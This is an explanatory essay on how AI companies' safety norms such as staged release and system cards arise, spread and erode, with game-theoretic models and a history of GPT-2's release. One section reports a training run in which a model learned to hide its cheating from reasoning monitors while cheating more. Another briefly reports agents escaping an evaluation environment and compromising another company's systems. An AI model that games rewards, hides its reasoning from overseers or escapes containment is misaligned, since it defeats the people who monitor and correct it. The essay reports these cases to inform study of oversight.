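# Tacit and Agreed Origins of AI Industry Safety Norms

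## What a safety norm is, and how to tell where one came from

A safety norm is a safety practice that several AI companies follow and that outsiders and rivals expect of them. The most relevant companies here build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose laboratory Google DeepMind makes Gemini; Meta, which became known for letting anyone download its Llama models; Microsoft; and xAI, which makes Grok. Some firms better known for other things, such as the chipmaker NVIDIA and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, have also trained models and had to decide how to release them.

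Four practices are central. In staged release, a developer gives a model out in steps, by size or by group of users, so that it can watch for harms between steps. Testing before release includes red-teaming, in which people try to make a model do harm in order to find its weaknesses before others do. Companies report on their models in model cards, which are short standard documents on intended uses, limits and test results, and in system cards, which are longer reports, published with a release, on the risks the company tested for and the safeguards it added. Companies also set capability thresholds in documents called frontier safety frameworks. These thresholds are levels of dangerous ability at which the companies say they will add safeguards or hold a model back.

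Some of these practices spread because companies copied one another. Companies have also signed joint promises about them, and governments have written some of them into law. A practice's origin may explain rather little about whether it survives, even though a joint promise looks firmer than a copied habit. Survival could depend mainly on what the practice costs, whether outsiders can see a breach, and whether a law backs it.

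### Why a shared habit is not yet a norm

For the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, a social norm exists when enough people know of a rule and prefer to follow it, provided they expect others to follow it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) separates two beliefs in this account: that others do behave this way, and that others think one ought to. A practice can therefore be common among companies without being a norm. In *The Rules We Live By*, Bicchieri gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which nearly everyone does but would go on doing whether or not they expected others to. AI companies would likewise back up their servers whatever they expected other companies to do.

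A norm can exist even where nobody appears to be obeying it. Bicchieri cites an anthropologist's report on the Ik, a starving hunter-gatherer people who had strong rules about sharing and returning favours. They hunted alone to avoid meeting anyone with a claim on the catch, and mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and be owed something later. They broke no rules, because they avoided the situations where the rules applied. If everyone expects a system card only with a full release, an AI company could do something similar by calling a release a "preview". A count of published system cards would not show that the norm had influenced the company.

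### Four origins

| Origin | What exists in writing | How other companies come to follow | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying without agreement | Often nothing, at most a blog post | They watch a rival and do likewise | Each company, silently |
| A unilateral policy that others copy | One company's promise, then its rivals' own versions | They read the first text and write their own | Each company, by editing its own text |
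| Joint pledge | One text that several companies sign | They sign, usually at a government's invitation | Each signatory, at the price of its word but with no legal penalty |
| Law or government order | A statute, regulation or order | They have to | Legislatures, governments and courts |

A norm that arises in the first way is tacit, meaning that it spread because companies watched and copied one another without an agreement. The joint pledge is agreed and the law is imposed, and everyone can read the terms of both.

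A unilateral policy is a written promise that one company makes and can change alone. Its text is as explicit as any pledge, but it spreads tacitly, because a rival that reads it and publishes something similar has made no promise to the first company and is owed none. Customers, journalists and employees can hold a company to its written policy, which they can hardly do with an unwritten habit, but other companies have no standing to complain if the policy changes. Some policies include a competitor-contingent clause, which lets the company relax a safeguard, or makes a pause conditional, depending on what its rivals do. Such a clause puts in writing the dependence on others' behavior that Bicchieri finds in social norms generally.

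### How companies come to act alike without agreeing

The economist Thomas Schelling showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can coordinate without communicating. In one of his puzzles, two people have to meet in New York City on a given day, but they haven't agreed on a place or time and can't contact each other. A majority of the people he asked chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon. His respondents lived around New Haven, Connecticut, which he acknowledged may have helped the station. Schelling called such an answer a focal point. It has to be conspicuous, and each person has to trust that the other finds it conspicuous too, but it need not be the best or fairest choice. When one AI developer makes a well-publicised decision about how to release a risky model, that decision can become a focal point for its rivals, who may have no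 settled view of how cautious to be but now have one obvious answer.

Schelling also thought that focal points matter when people bargain openly. A negotiator who has demanded 60 percent can retreat to 50 and hold there, but if he retreats to 49, the other side will expect him to keep conceding. If Schelling is right, a safety norm with a clear line ("no release before the test results are out") should be easier to defend than one that is a matter of degree ("adequate testing"), whether it arose tacitly or by agreement. He also concluded that there is no sharp boundary between tacit and explicit bargaining, which is consistent with the mixed case above.

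The philosopher David Lewis built on Schelling in *Convention* (1969), and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes his account as still arguably the received view in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out the definition. A regularity in how a group behaves in some recurring situation is a convention if five things are true, and are common knowledge in the group:

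1. everyone conforms to it;
2. everyone expects everyone else to conform;
3. everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions;
4. everyone prefers that all conform, provided that at least all but one do;
5. there is some incompatible alternative that everyone would likewise prefer all to follow, if at least all but one followed it.

Driving on the right is the usual example. It needs little enforcement, because a driver who alone keeps to the left will crash.

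Safety practices fit this definition only in part. The layout of a system card comes close, because many layouts would do and readers benefit if companies settle on one. Holding a finished model back for a month of tests fits less well, because a company may well want every rival to wait while it alone does not, and then the fourth condition fails. Bicchieri classes rules of this kind as social norms and keeps "convention" for cases where conforming does not clash with self-interest. On her account, a social norm can make cooperation worthwhile, but only while each party expects enough of the others to comply; without that expectation, people go back to pursuing their own interests. Lewis therefore explains how companies settle on the form of a practice much better than why they would keep following it when it conflicts with their interests.

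Sociologists reached the same question by studying organisations. In 1983 Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field grow so alike, and identified three pressures, which they called coercive, mimetic and normative. *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) retells one of their cases, the New York public television station WNET during the Reagan-era budget cuts. The station faced coercive pressure because it depended on government money and had to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington. Mimetic pressure leads organisations to copy their competitors, especially when times are uncertain. Normative pressure comes from the professions, because people take their ideas of good practice with them when they change employers. At WNET, consultants recommended a more top-down structure, and the station ended up looking like any other broadcaster.

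All three pressures act on AI companies, and the professional one is easy to overlook. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis, draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021. It found that an OpenAI employee was in contact with similar teams at other companies, including Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. In March 2019, staff of OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings AI companies together, held a dinner where researchers and managers discussed whether companies should check research for malicious uses before publishing it. They reached no agreement, but one guest, a leader at a major laboratory who had recently designed its review process, left keen to look into adding such a check. This kind of influence falls somewhere between explicit agreement and tacit copying. Shevlane also argues that companies can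 adopt norms more easily than universities can, because they have internal review and the authority to block a publication.

An organisation may copy what most others do, what organisations of a certain kind do, or what seems to have turned out well. *Modes of Interorganizational Imitation* found that all three kinds of copying occur independently of one another. Uncertainty made organisations more likely to copy common practices and, to some extent, particular kinds of organisation, but not practices that seemed to have turned out well. They copied those only when the results were highly visible. Disasters prevented by safety testing are almost invisible, so AI companies probably copy safety practices mostly because they are common or because a prominent rival has them. If so, the spread of a practice is weak evidence that it works.

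### Signs of origin

Companies seldom announce that they are copying, so one has to infer it. Dates are the best place to start. If several companies followed a practice before any pledge contained it, the pledge cannot have started it, though it may have spread it further or fixed its wording. For most of the practices here, the date to check against is July 2023, when leading companies made a joint pledge at the White House. Dates can mislead a little, because a company that knows a pledge is coming may adopt a practice early to have something to show.

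The second sign is borrowed wording. If one company's document uses another's unusual terms or order of sections, its writers have probably read the other document. Occasionally a company says openly that it is following another. After OpenAI decided in 2019 to release its language model GPT-2 in stages, Hugging Face wrote that it was "aligning ourselves with OpenAI" and would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. Once two companies have signed the same pledge, shared wording is weaker evidence that one copied the other, because both may have taken it from the pledge.

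The reasons companies give need more care. The Israeli company AI21 followed OpenAI's release schedule while stating that it thought people overrated the danger of fake news. This is unusually good evidence of copying, because AI21 was not persuaded by the argument for the schedule. NVIDIA, which also kept back a large language model that year, is a weaker case. Shevlane's source for its motive, avoiding bad press, is an OpenAI employee, who had no inside view of NVIDIA's decision and some reason to think OpenAI influential. Google, Microsoft and Facebook (now Meta) quietly withheld models or parts of models in the same period, but Shevlane could not get interviews with the researchers concerned. Motives can also be mixed. Someone at Hugging Face told Shevlane that releasing a rival model would have been unfair to OpenAI, given how much Hugging Face had borrowed from its work, and also that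 they assumed OpenAI would release its own model soon.

The last sign is whether companies that did not sign a pledge follow the practice anyway. If they follow it about as faithfully as the signatories, companies evidently do not need to sign the pledge to adopt the practice. The pledge may still have had an effect, because non-signatories may be copying companies that signed.

### What counts as holding

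We learn how strong a norm is mainly from stress tests, occasions when keeping it put a company at a disadvantage, such as a delay while a rival released. Each can end in one of four ways. The norm is *kept* if the company accepts the disadvantage, for example by waiting or by publishing an embarrassing result. It is *kept in form but thinned* if the company still publishes the document or runs the test, but with less in it than before, as when it cuts weeks of testing to days. It is *suspended* if the company stops following it for a time or under a stated condition but leaves the promise in place. This includes relying on a competitor-contingent clause, even though doing so breaks none of the company's own rules. It is *dropped* if the company deletes the promise, or stops the practice and shows no sign of resuming it.

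Thinning is the hardest to detect, since it leaves the outward signs intact and companies rarely describe it. Other people's reactions can help reveal it. Lewis argued that conventions tend to become norms because people reproach or distrust anyone they see break one. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert, whose objections the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, pointed out that a rule can persist even when most people no longer follow it. A circle of friends may still think one ought to send thank-you notes after dinner when hardly anyone does. So if critics protest when a company publishes a thin system card, the norm still exists even though the company has failed to meet it, but if nobody remarks on it, the expectation has probably gone as well.

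### The limits of the method

There are far too few frontier companies and practices for statistics, and one company's change of mind can alter the overall pattern. Origins are also mixed more often than the table shows. A practice may begin as one company's policy, spread by copying, enter a pledge and then be written into a statute, so all four origins may be supporting it by the time it faces a stress test.

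The comparison is also confounded. Legislators find it easier to require what most companies already do, so norms with legal backing may seem durable partly because they were easy to follow from the start. Practices from 2019 faced early tests when much less money was at stake than now.

Above all, no one can observe what a company would have done without the norm. When a company holds a model back, it may be following a norm, it may be worried about legal risk, or the model may not be ready. Bicchieri notes that when people obey a rule that forbids something, there is nothing to see, and only their beliefs and expectations can show whether the rule was the reason. For AI companies, those beliefs mostly have to be inferred from public statements, a few interviews and the occasional leaked or disclosed document.

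## Why a company follows its rivals' safety practices, and when it stops

Game theorists analyse norms that clash with self-interest as repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice repeatedly and can respond to each other's earlier choices. A small example with made-up numbers shows the conditions such a norm needs to last.

### A worked example

Suppose two AI companies both spend a month testing each model before they release it, and call each round of releases one period. While both keep this norm, each earns 10 a period. A company that skips the tests gets to market first and earns 14 a period for L periods, until its rival notices. The rival then stops testing too, and both earn 6 a period from then on, because neither has a head start and customers trust both less. Suppose also that a company testing alone would earn less than 6. Otherwise, the rival might have no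 reason to stop testing in response.

Companies value distant earnings less than immediate ones. The discount factor, d, expresses this as a number. If d is 0.8, earning 10 next period is worth as much as earning 8 now. A company may have a low d because it is impatient or because it doubts there will be a next period, since it may run out of money or a rival may win the market outright.

Earning 10 in every period is worth 10 + 10d + 10d² and so on, which adds up to 10/(1 − d). A company that breaks the norm earns 14 for the first L periods, worth 14(1 − d^L)/(1 − d), and 6 in every period after that, worth 6d^L/(1 − d). Keeping the norm is at least as good if

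10/(1 − d) ≥ [14(1 − d^L) + 6d^L]/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) leaves 10 ≥ 14 − 8d^L, so d^L must be at least 1/2. If the rival notices after one period, d must be at least 0.5. If it takes four, d must be at least the fourth root of 1/2, or about 0.84, so a company with a d of 0.8 would break the norm, because keeping it is worth 50 and breaking it is worth about 53.6.

Now suppose the companies have signed a public pledge, and one that breaks it suffers a one-off loss of reputation, k, when the breach comes to light. That loss lies L periods away, so today it counts as d^L × k. Subtracting it from what the breaker earns gives

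10/(1 − d) ≥ (14 − 8d^L)/(1 − d) − d^L × k,

and therefore

k ≥ (4 − 8d^L)/[d^L(1 − d)].

With d at 0.8 and L at 4, d^L is 0.4096 and k has to be about 8.8. The pledge saves the norm if breaking it costs the company nearly a full period's earnings in lost trust. A company also loses some trust when it breaks a unilateral policy, so a pledge adds only the difference between the two losses. If the pledge depends on what competitors do, k is smaller.

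Meeting the condition shows only that the norm can survive. Skipping the tests is also stable if both companies do it from the start, because neither would gain by testing alone. Which outcome they reach depends on what each expects the other to do, and Schelling's idea of focal points helps explain those expectations.

### When outsiders cannot see the breach

The delay before anyone notices does most of the work in this example.

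| Periods before the breach is seen | Lowest d at which the norm survives without a pledge | Reputational cost needed if d is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | none |
| 3 | 0.79 | none |
| 4 | 0.84 | 8.8 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 79 |
| Never seen | none is high enough | no amount is enough |

A pledge therefore makes the most difference when breaches come to light, but slowly. One that included audits might help more by exposing breaches sooner than by increasing the damage to a company's reputation. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) similarly concludes that when two countries agree to pause AI development, cheaper monitoring and faster responses keep cooperation going for longer, but voluntary cooperation fails once monitoring costs more than either country gains from cooperating. In the example above, each company gains 4 a period from the norm (10 minus 6), so the companies could not afford monitoring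 that cost each of them more than that.

Some breaches may never be detected. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text to catch a model that is cheating at its task. If a developer penalises the model in training whenever the text mentions a cheat, the model might learn to stop mentioning its cheats while continuing to cheat. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which this seems to have happened. According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61 percent less frequent over the run, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of cheats the model did not mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible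 to the training process, the model kept mentioning cheats about as often as before. This makes training in general an unlikely cause of the change, though the evidence comes from a single small experiment.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the run to illustrate why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Rivals could hardly have learned such a rule by watching Google, because nobody outside a company sees how it trains its models. The rule has to spread through what companies publish and through researchers who talk to one another or change jobs. Publishing an experiment is a good way to spread it because other companies can check the result by repeating the experiment, though they still have to trust Google's claim that it follows the rule.

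At best, outsiders can look for side effects. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because no benchmark yet measured that ability. Training pressure on the reasoning might produce it, but so might other things. Google's penalty reached the reasoning by accident, according to Dragan and Popa, so a company could break the rule without knowing it.

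A norm like this may last even though, by the arithmetic above, it should collapse, because a company that breaks it damages its own ability to catch a cheating model. If that harm is large enough, breaking the norm earns the company less than 10 instead of 14, and a sensible company will keep to it whatever its rivals do. In Bicchieri's terms, the rule would then be closer to brushing one's teeth than to a social norm. The companies most likely to break it are those that care more about how the model's reasoning looks to customers than about what they can learn from it.

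### Higher stakes and more rivals

A bigger temptation also makes the norm harder to keep. If skipping the tests earned 18 a period instead of 14, d^L would have to be at least 2/3. With a delay of four periods, d would have to be at least about 0.90, and a company with a d of 0.8 would need to face a reputational cost of about 38 instead of 8.8. So a pledge that was strong enough when little money was at stake can fail when more is at stake, even if neither its wording nor the value companies place on their reputations has changed.

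The norm depends on the least patient company, and a larger group is more likely to include one that is too impatient. If each company has a 90 percent chance of being patient enough, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are is 81 percent for two companies but only 53 percent for six. A larger group also has more trouble targeting its response. If one small company cheats and all the others stop testing in reply, they may hurt one another more than they hurt the cheat.

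Companies that follow the norm cannot punish a rival that never joined by withdrawing cooperation, because it never cooperated with them in the first place. Suppose such a rival takes enough business to cut what the others earn under the norm from 10 to 8, and the other figures stay the same. Then d has to be at least 0.75 even if breaches come to light after one period, and about 0.93 if they take four. If the rival cuts those earnings to 6, the companies that keep the norm no longer have any future earnings to lose by breaking it, so the norm fails however patient they are.

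### An experiment with a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave under this pressure. They paired participants online and asked each to play a company racing to develop a technology. In every round a player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more immediately. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each, while an Unsafe player facing a Safe one earned 2.4 and left the other with 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. A winner could also suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the task. The chance of a setback rose with the share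 of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people and included 338 in the main analysis. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 58.4 percent of the time on average, with 64 percent in the lowest-risk group and about 56 percent in each of the other two. Pairs in those two groups could have expected to earn more by always playing Safe. The researchers calculate that a pair who always chose Safe could expect 59 units each. By their formula, a pair who always chose Unsafe could expect about 27 each in the 60 percent group and 7 in the 90 percent group. Slow detection cannot explain the Unsafe choices, because players saw each other's choices after every round. The prize probably explains some of them, since a single Unsafe round is enough to beat an opponent who always plays Safe.

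The hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made no significant difference, and people's general willingness to gamble did not predict their choices. The paper's title overstates the evidence for its finding, which comes from analyses they chose afterwards. They report that trailing players chose Unsafe more often than leading ones, and support this with a chart and regressions, but give no overall rate for trailing players. In the fullest regression, when both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead was associated with about 26 percent lower odds of choosing Unsafe. That result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and was no longer significant when they left out the player's first-round choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimated effect of being ahead was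 to raise the odds of choosing Unsafe again.

The evidence that players react to an opponent's behavior looks stronger. In one of the simpler regressions, a player whose opponent had just chosen Unsafe had about 2.4 times the odds of choosing it next. In the type of analysis planned beforehand, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance. This reaction is partly good for norms, because a threat to respond to a breach deters people only if breaches do draw a response, but it also means that one breach can set off others.

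### A model in which a pledge to slow down fails

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI companies as three labs racing towards an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab always devotes 5 percent of its computing power to safety research and chooses what share to use for making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any one lab wipes out all three. If there is no catastrophe, the labs compete for a commercial prize, and a lab that arrives a year before a rival has 2.5 times that rival's odds of winning it. Gan takes the main figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the race at full speed lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. These figures are judgments, and Gan treats them as a scenario.

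In Gan's model, a lab accepts another month of delay only if it removes enough risk. Gan measures risk as cumulative hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole race. If a common rule slowed all three labs together, a month of delay would only postpone their earnings, and a cut in hazard of 0.25 percent would make up for that. A lab deciding alone bears only a third of the hazard it adds, so it wants a cut three times as large, 0.75 percent. It also worries that a rival will take the prize while it waits, so it wants a further cut of 7.5 percent, for a total of about 8.3 percent. Racing labs therefore finish in 18 months, whereas under the best common rule they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6 percent.

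A voluntary pledge to move at that slower pace fails in the model because, by then, another month of delay lowers the risk by only about 0.25 percent. Each lab would want a reduction of 8.3 percent to accept the delay, so each gains by speeding up again. If one lab kept its word regardless, the other two would slow down somewhat, from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 57 percent. Gan also doesn't expect the White House pledge of September 2026 to slow the race, since it lets each company choose its own speed. Requiring more safety research works better, though labs undo part of the benefit by racing faster. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe falls to about 54 percent.

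The prediction about pledges depends heavily on the assumption that each lab picks one constant speed and cannot change it when another lab cheats. This removes the threat of retaliation, which sustains the norm in the two-company example. Gan acknowledges that the result could change if labs could respond to each other over time. The model is good evidence that a pledge on speed will fail if nobody responds to a breach, but it does not show whether companies that watched one another closely could keep such a pledge.

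Gan also assumes the speed of the race and then sets the strength of the contest to match it, so the model cannot be used to estimate how strong the contest is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a lab deciding alone wants a cut of 1.7 percent instead of 8.3. Even 1.7 percent is well above the 0.25 percent that would satisfy labs under a common rule. The required cut also rises with the number of labs, from 5.0 percent with two to 10.6 percent with four. But that holds only if the total danger at a given speed does not depend on how many labs there are. If each new lab adds its own danger, more labs do not necessarily make each one race harder, although they still increase the overall risk in the cases Gan calculates.

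### What the games leave out

Nobody has measured d, k or L for a real AI company. Such models can help identify the circumstances in which a norm is likely to fail, but they cannot explain why a particular norm failed.

The experiment is also an imperfect model of the AI industry. Participants played for about 20 minutes to earn a bonus of at most £5, and the setbacks hurt only the players. AI companies have investors, regulators and employees who may resign, and much of the harm from an accident would fall on other people.

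The games also treat breaking a norm as a decision. In a real company, many people make small judgments about how much testing is enough for a release, and the company can break a norm without any of them thinking that they are doing so.

### Erosion without a decision

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this slower process the normalisation of deviance in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*. An organisation departs from its own safety standard, nothing bad happens, and after enough repetitions the departure becomes the standard. Barkett, Graham and colleagues argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) that AI companies are prone to it.

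Engineers had documented erosion in the space shuttle's rubber seals for years, and each safe flight made it seem more tolerable. At first, people who wanted to fly had to show that it was safe, but by the night before the January 1986 launch, engineers who wanted to postpone because of freezing weather had to show that it was unsafe. They could not, so the launch went ahead, and *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven astronauts.

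Barkett and colleagues add two more disasters. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which partly melted down in 1979, operators had got used to handling small faults informally, so the people with authority to act did not learn about them. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, Boeing's own employees did much of the safety certification for the regulator. Barkett and colleagues draw four mechanisms from these cases and earlier research: pressure to produce, treating past success as proof of safety, information stuck inside the organisation, and overseers who lose their independence. They see all four at AI companies. Their case is strongest on oversight, because AI companies largely write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies and tests.

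Neither protection in the repeated game prevents this kind of drift. A company that cuts its testing by a tenth at every release does less than half the original amount after seven releases, but no single cut looks like a breach that a rival would respond to. And a reputational penalty does not deter people who believe they are following the rules.

It is harder to show that this is happening now. Barkett and colleagues chose disasters that investigators had documented thoroughly, and they accept that such cases show how drift works but not how often it ends badly. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found these dynamics in every industry it examined, including aviation, healthcare and rail. This suggests that drift is common. But if it is common in industries where most organisations never have a disaster, finding it at an AI company is a weak sign that a disaster is coming.

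Barkett and colleagues cite safety researchers' resignations and companies' rewritten policies as evidence about AI, but both could also happen at companies that were learning as they went. They concede this, writing that "consistency is not proof". They also point to July 2026, when OpenAI agents under evaluation escaped their test environment and compromised another company's systems. That incident shows that the danger is real, but not that OpenAI had been lowering its standards beforehand. A public failure may even interrupt a drift toward lower standards, because the drift depends on nothing going wrong.

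They propose a way to tell whether companies are learning or deviance is becoming normal, but have not tried it yet. Researchers could collect successive versions of each company's safety policies and see what events precede the changes. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new safety findings and make the thresholds clearer or stricter, whereas if deviance is becoming normal, revisions should follow competitive events and make the rules more permissive.

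The comparison is worth making, but some cases will be ambiguous. A rival's release adds competitive pressure, but it also provides new information about what such models can do. A company can also test less thoroughly without changing its published policy. And the dates would look the same whether a company knowingly relaxed its rules because a rival had or did so without ever deciding to. The comparison could show that competition was eroding a norm, but only testimony or internal documents could show whether anyone had decided to abandon it.

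## Staged release, from GPT-2 in 2019 to the restricted models of 2026

Some of that testimony exists for staged release. People who started the practice in 2019, copied it or undermined it explained their reasons to Shevlane, and several had already published those reasons.

### Nine months of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model continued text that a user began, and it stayed coherent for longer than earlier models could. Given two sentences about a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it invented an evolutionary biologist from the University of La Paz who had discovered them. OpenAI had trained the model in four sizes, measured by the number of parameters, which are the values that training adjusts. It published the smallest and withheld the other three, along with the training data and the full training code.

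OpenAI published a timeline of the first three steps that August, and CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, recorded the fourth.

| Month in 2019 | Largest version anyone could download | OpenAI's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | People might use the larger versions to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale, and AI researchers needed to start discussing what to publish |
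| May | 355 million | Gaps between releases give people time to study the models and their effects |
| August | 774 million | OpenAI had found no malicious use so far and several beneficial uses, and outside partners were studying the full model |
| November | 1.5 billion | The feared wave of machine-written disinformation had not appeared |

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and it did not begin to speak of a "staged release" until May, as MIT Technology Review reported in *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

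The evidence behind the August step was mixed. Researchers at Cornell University had found that 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real articles from *The New York Times*. Software for detecting machine-written text was right at most about 95 percent of the time, but OpenAI thought it would need to be right at least 99.9 percent of the time. The company wrote that the findings on readers made it more cautious in general, but it released the next version because nobody seemed to be misusing the last one. A senior OpenAI employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, admitted that other groups' similar models had contributed to the November decision.

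Cameron also described how the policy began. Staff had been trying out the model during 2018, and some were alarmed enough to say it should not come out before the American midterm elections that November. They also saw holding it back as a symbolic step, because they expected much more dangerous models within five years and thought researchers should practise withholding things before it mattered. Then, in January 2019, researchers at Google published a blog post about a related model and listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting uses. Cameron and colleagues concluded that Google would soon be talking about the same ability without any warning, and that OpenAI should frame the subject first. Competition therefore helped start this norm, since OpenAI could set the example only if it moved before Google.

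### Who followed, and why

The companies that copied OpenAI mostly matched the size of the models it had released. When AI21 published its own text generator that summer, it released only a version with 345 million parameters, which it described as the same size as the GPT-2 model already available to the public. Parameter count was a good Schelling focal point because every developer knew its own model's count and could match OpenAI's without consulting it.

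OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by model size, but size was a poor measure of danger. A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI trained a model called Grover to write fake news so that they could study how to detect it. They too held back the largest version at first. People rated Grover's propaganda as more trustworthy than human-written propaganda, and Grover needed fewer attempts than GPT-2 to produce a convincing article. A developer could therefore follow OpenAI's schedule exactly and still release a model more useful to propagandists than GPT-2.

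The reasons for following differed considerably. Hugging Face and AI21 both acted out of courtesy. Hugging Face wanted to be fair to OpenAI, and AI21 attributed its decision to "respect for our colleagues". This required little sacrifice from Hugging Face, which expected the full model to come out soon anyway.

Fear of disapproval is best documented for Grover. Its lead author, Rowan Zellers, told Shevlane that nobody needed to worry about the model, because the team had also built a good detector. He still held back the largest version because releasing it immediately might "rub people the wrong way". His account is first-hand, unlike the one of NVIDIA's fear of bad press.

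The companies that followed OpenAI in withholding systems showed less sign of believing in the risk than one might expect. Facebook withheld a poker-playing program, reportedly because people could use it to cheat online, but that had little to do with GPT-2. Google withheld a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters in January 2020, citing safety and bias. The next month, Microsoft announced a language model with 17 billion parameters but did not release it, which Cameron attributed to worries about machine-written text. OpenAI had already released all of GPT-2 by then, so neither Google nor Microsoft was waiting for its next step. They may have been following a habit of withholding large models that began with GPT-2, and they may also have seen commercial value in keeping such models to themselves. Without interviews from inside either project, it is hard to tell the two explanations apart.

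Microsoft's handling of another chatbot shows how superficial compliance could be. The company published the model without a small piece of code needed to generate replies, but one of the researchers used the project's own page to link to replacements written by other people.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, came closest to accepting the norm as a norm. In June 2019 he announced that he had reproduced the largest GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, called him and explained the possible misuses in detail. Leahy accepted the point but still leaned towards publishing. He then spoke to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley that works on the safety of very advanced AI. The researcher told him that releasing GPT-2 would probably do little harm, but that it mattered whether AI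 developers got used to taking their time, because one day they would build something truly dangerous. Leahy changed his mind at once. He did not want to become the famous first case of someone who refused to cooperate. His model turned out to be much weaker than the original, so publishing it would have done little damage.

Companies also had one early chance to agree on a rule, at the Partnership on AI dinner in March 2019, but did not take it. The Partnership published a summary of the discussion and in June began working with OpenAI on questions that scientists might ask themselves before publishing, but it had no power to impose answers. With no agreed rule to follow after the dinner, Hugging Face, the Grover team and AI21 copied OpenAI when they made their own release decisions, and some of them said they were doing so.

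### How the delay ended

Training a model like the largest GPT-2 cost between $25,000 and $50,000, which excluded most hobbyists but few laboratories. Google helped pay for the training.

A Google programme lent researchers computing power free of charge. Leahy was using it but found his allotment too weak for the full model. When he mentioned in feedback to the programme's staff that he was trying to build GPT-2, they offered him far more powerful hardware. He valued the computing he used at about $43,000. Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, used about $500,000 worth, although Gokaslan said that they had wasted most of it and that a patient person could do the job for under $10,000. He said the programme's staff were happy to help but asked the students to release the model quietly.

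Google had a commercial reason to be generous. Its chips were then the easiest to use for a model like GPT-2. Developers have to fit a large model's code to a particular kind of chip, so every replication on Google's chips gave later researchers a reason to rent more of them. NVIDIA, the main competitor in chips, had the same incentive. It published the code for training its 8.3-billion-parameter model, which sold chips because anyone with enough NVIDIA chips could build something similar. It kept the model itself private, and releasing it would have attracted bad press. In the terms used here, NVIDIA kept the norm in form but thinned it.

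On 20 August OpenAI wrote that coordination was "difficult, but possible", noting that nobody had yet publicly released a model as large as the full GPT-2. Two days later, the Brown students Gokaslan and Cohen released one. In September Salesforce published a slightly larger model that users could steer towards a chosen style, including that of a conspiracy-theory forum. Its researchers had consulted the Partnership on AI beforehand but had not contacted OpenAI's policy team. The Brown students had not contacted the policy team either, although they had emailed some of GPT-2's creators for technical advice and received no reply. The Grover team then published its largest model too, because other large models were already available.

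Shevlane estimates that staged release kept a model comparable to the full GPT-2 out of malicious hands for about four to seven months. OpenAI achieved this delay without a contract or a law. Detection, which was central to the two-company example, hardly mattered here because everyone could see the breaches, and in some cases the people responsible announced them in advance. But OpenAI had no response that would hurt a graduate student or a chip seller, and for Leahy the mystery around GPT-2 had been part of the attraction.

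### From downloads to an interface

OpenAI changed its release method with GPT-3, which it announced in 2020. Users sent text to OpenAI's computers through an interface and received the model's output, but never held a copy of the model. Of the three new ways of sharing AI research that Shevlane studied, this one departed most from normal scientific publishing and gave the developer the most control over how people used the model. GPT-3 also cost far more to train than GPT-2, so fewer outsiders could reproduce it.

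OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by model size, and each step was irreversible because nobody can recall a downloaded file. With GPT-3, the interface let OpenAI admit groups of users one at a time from a waiting list, charge them, monitor what they did and cut them off. Holding the model back was now part of a business, so the norm's survival in this period is weak evidence of self-restraint.

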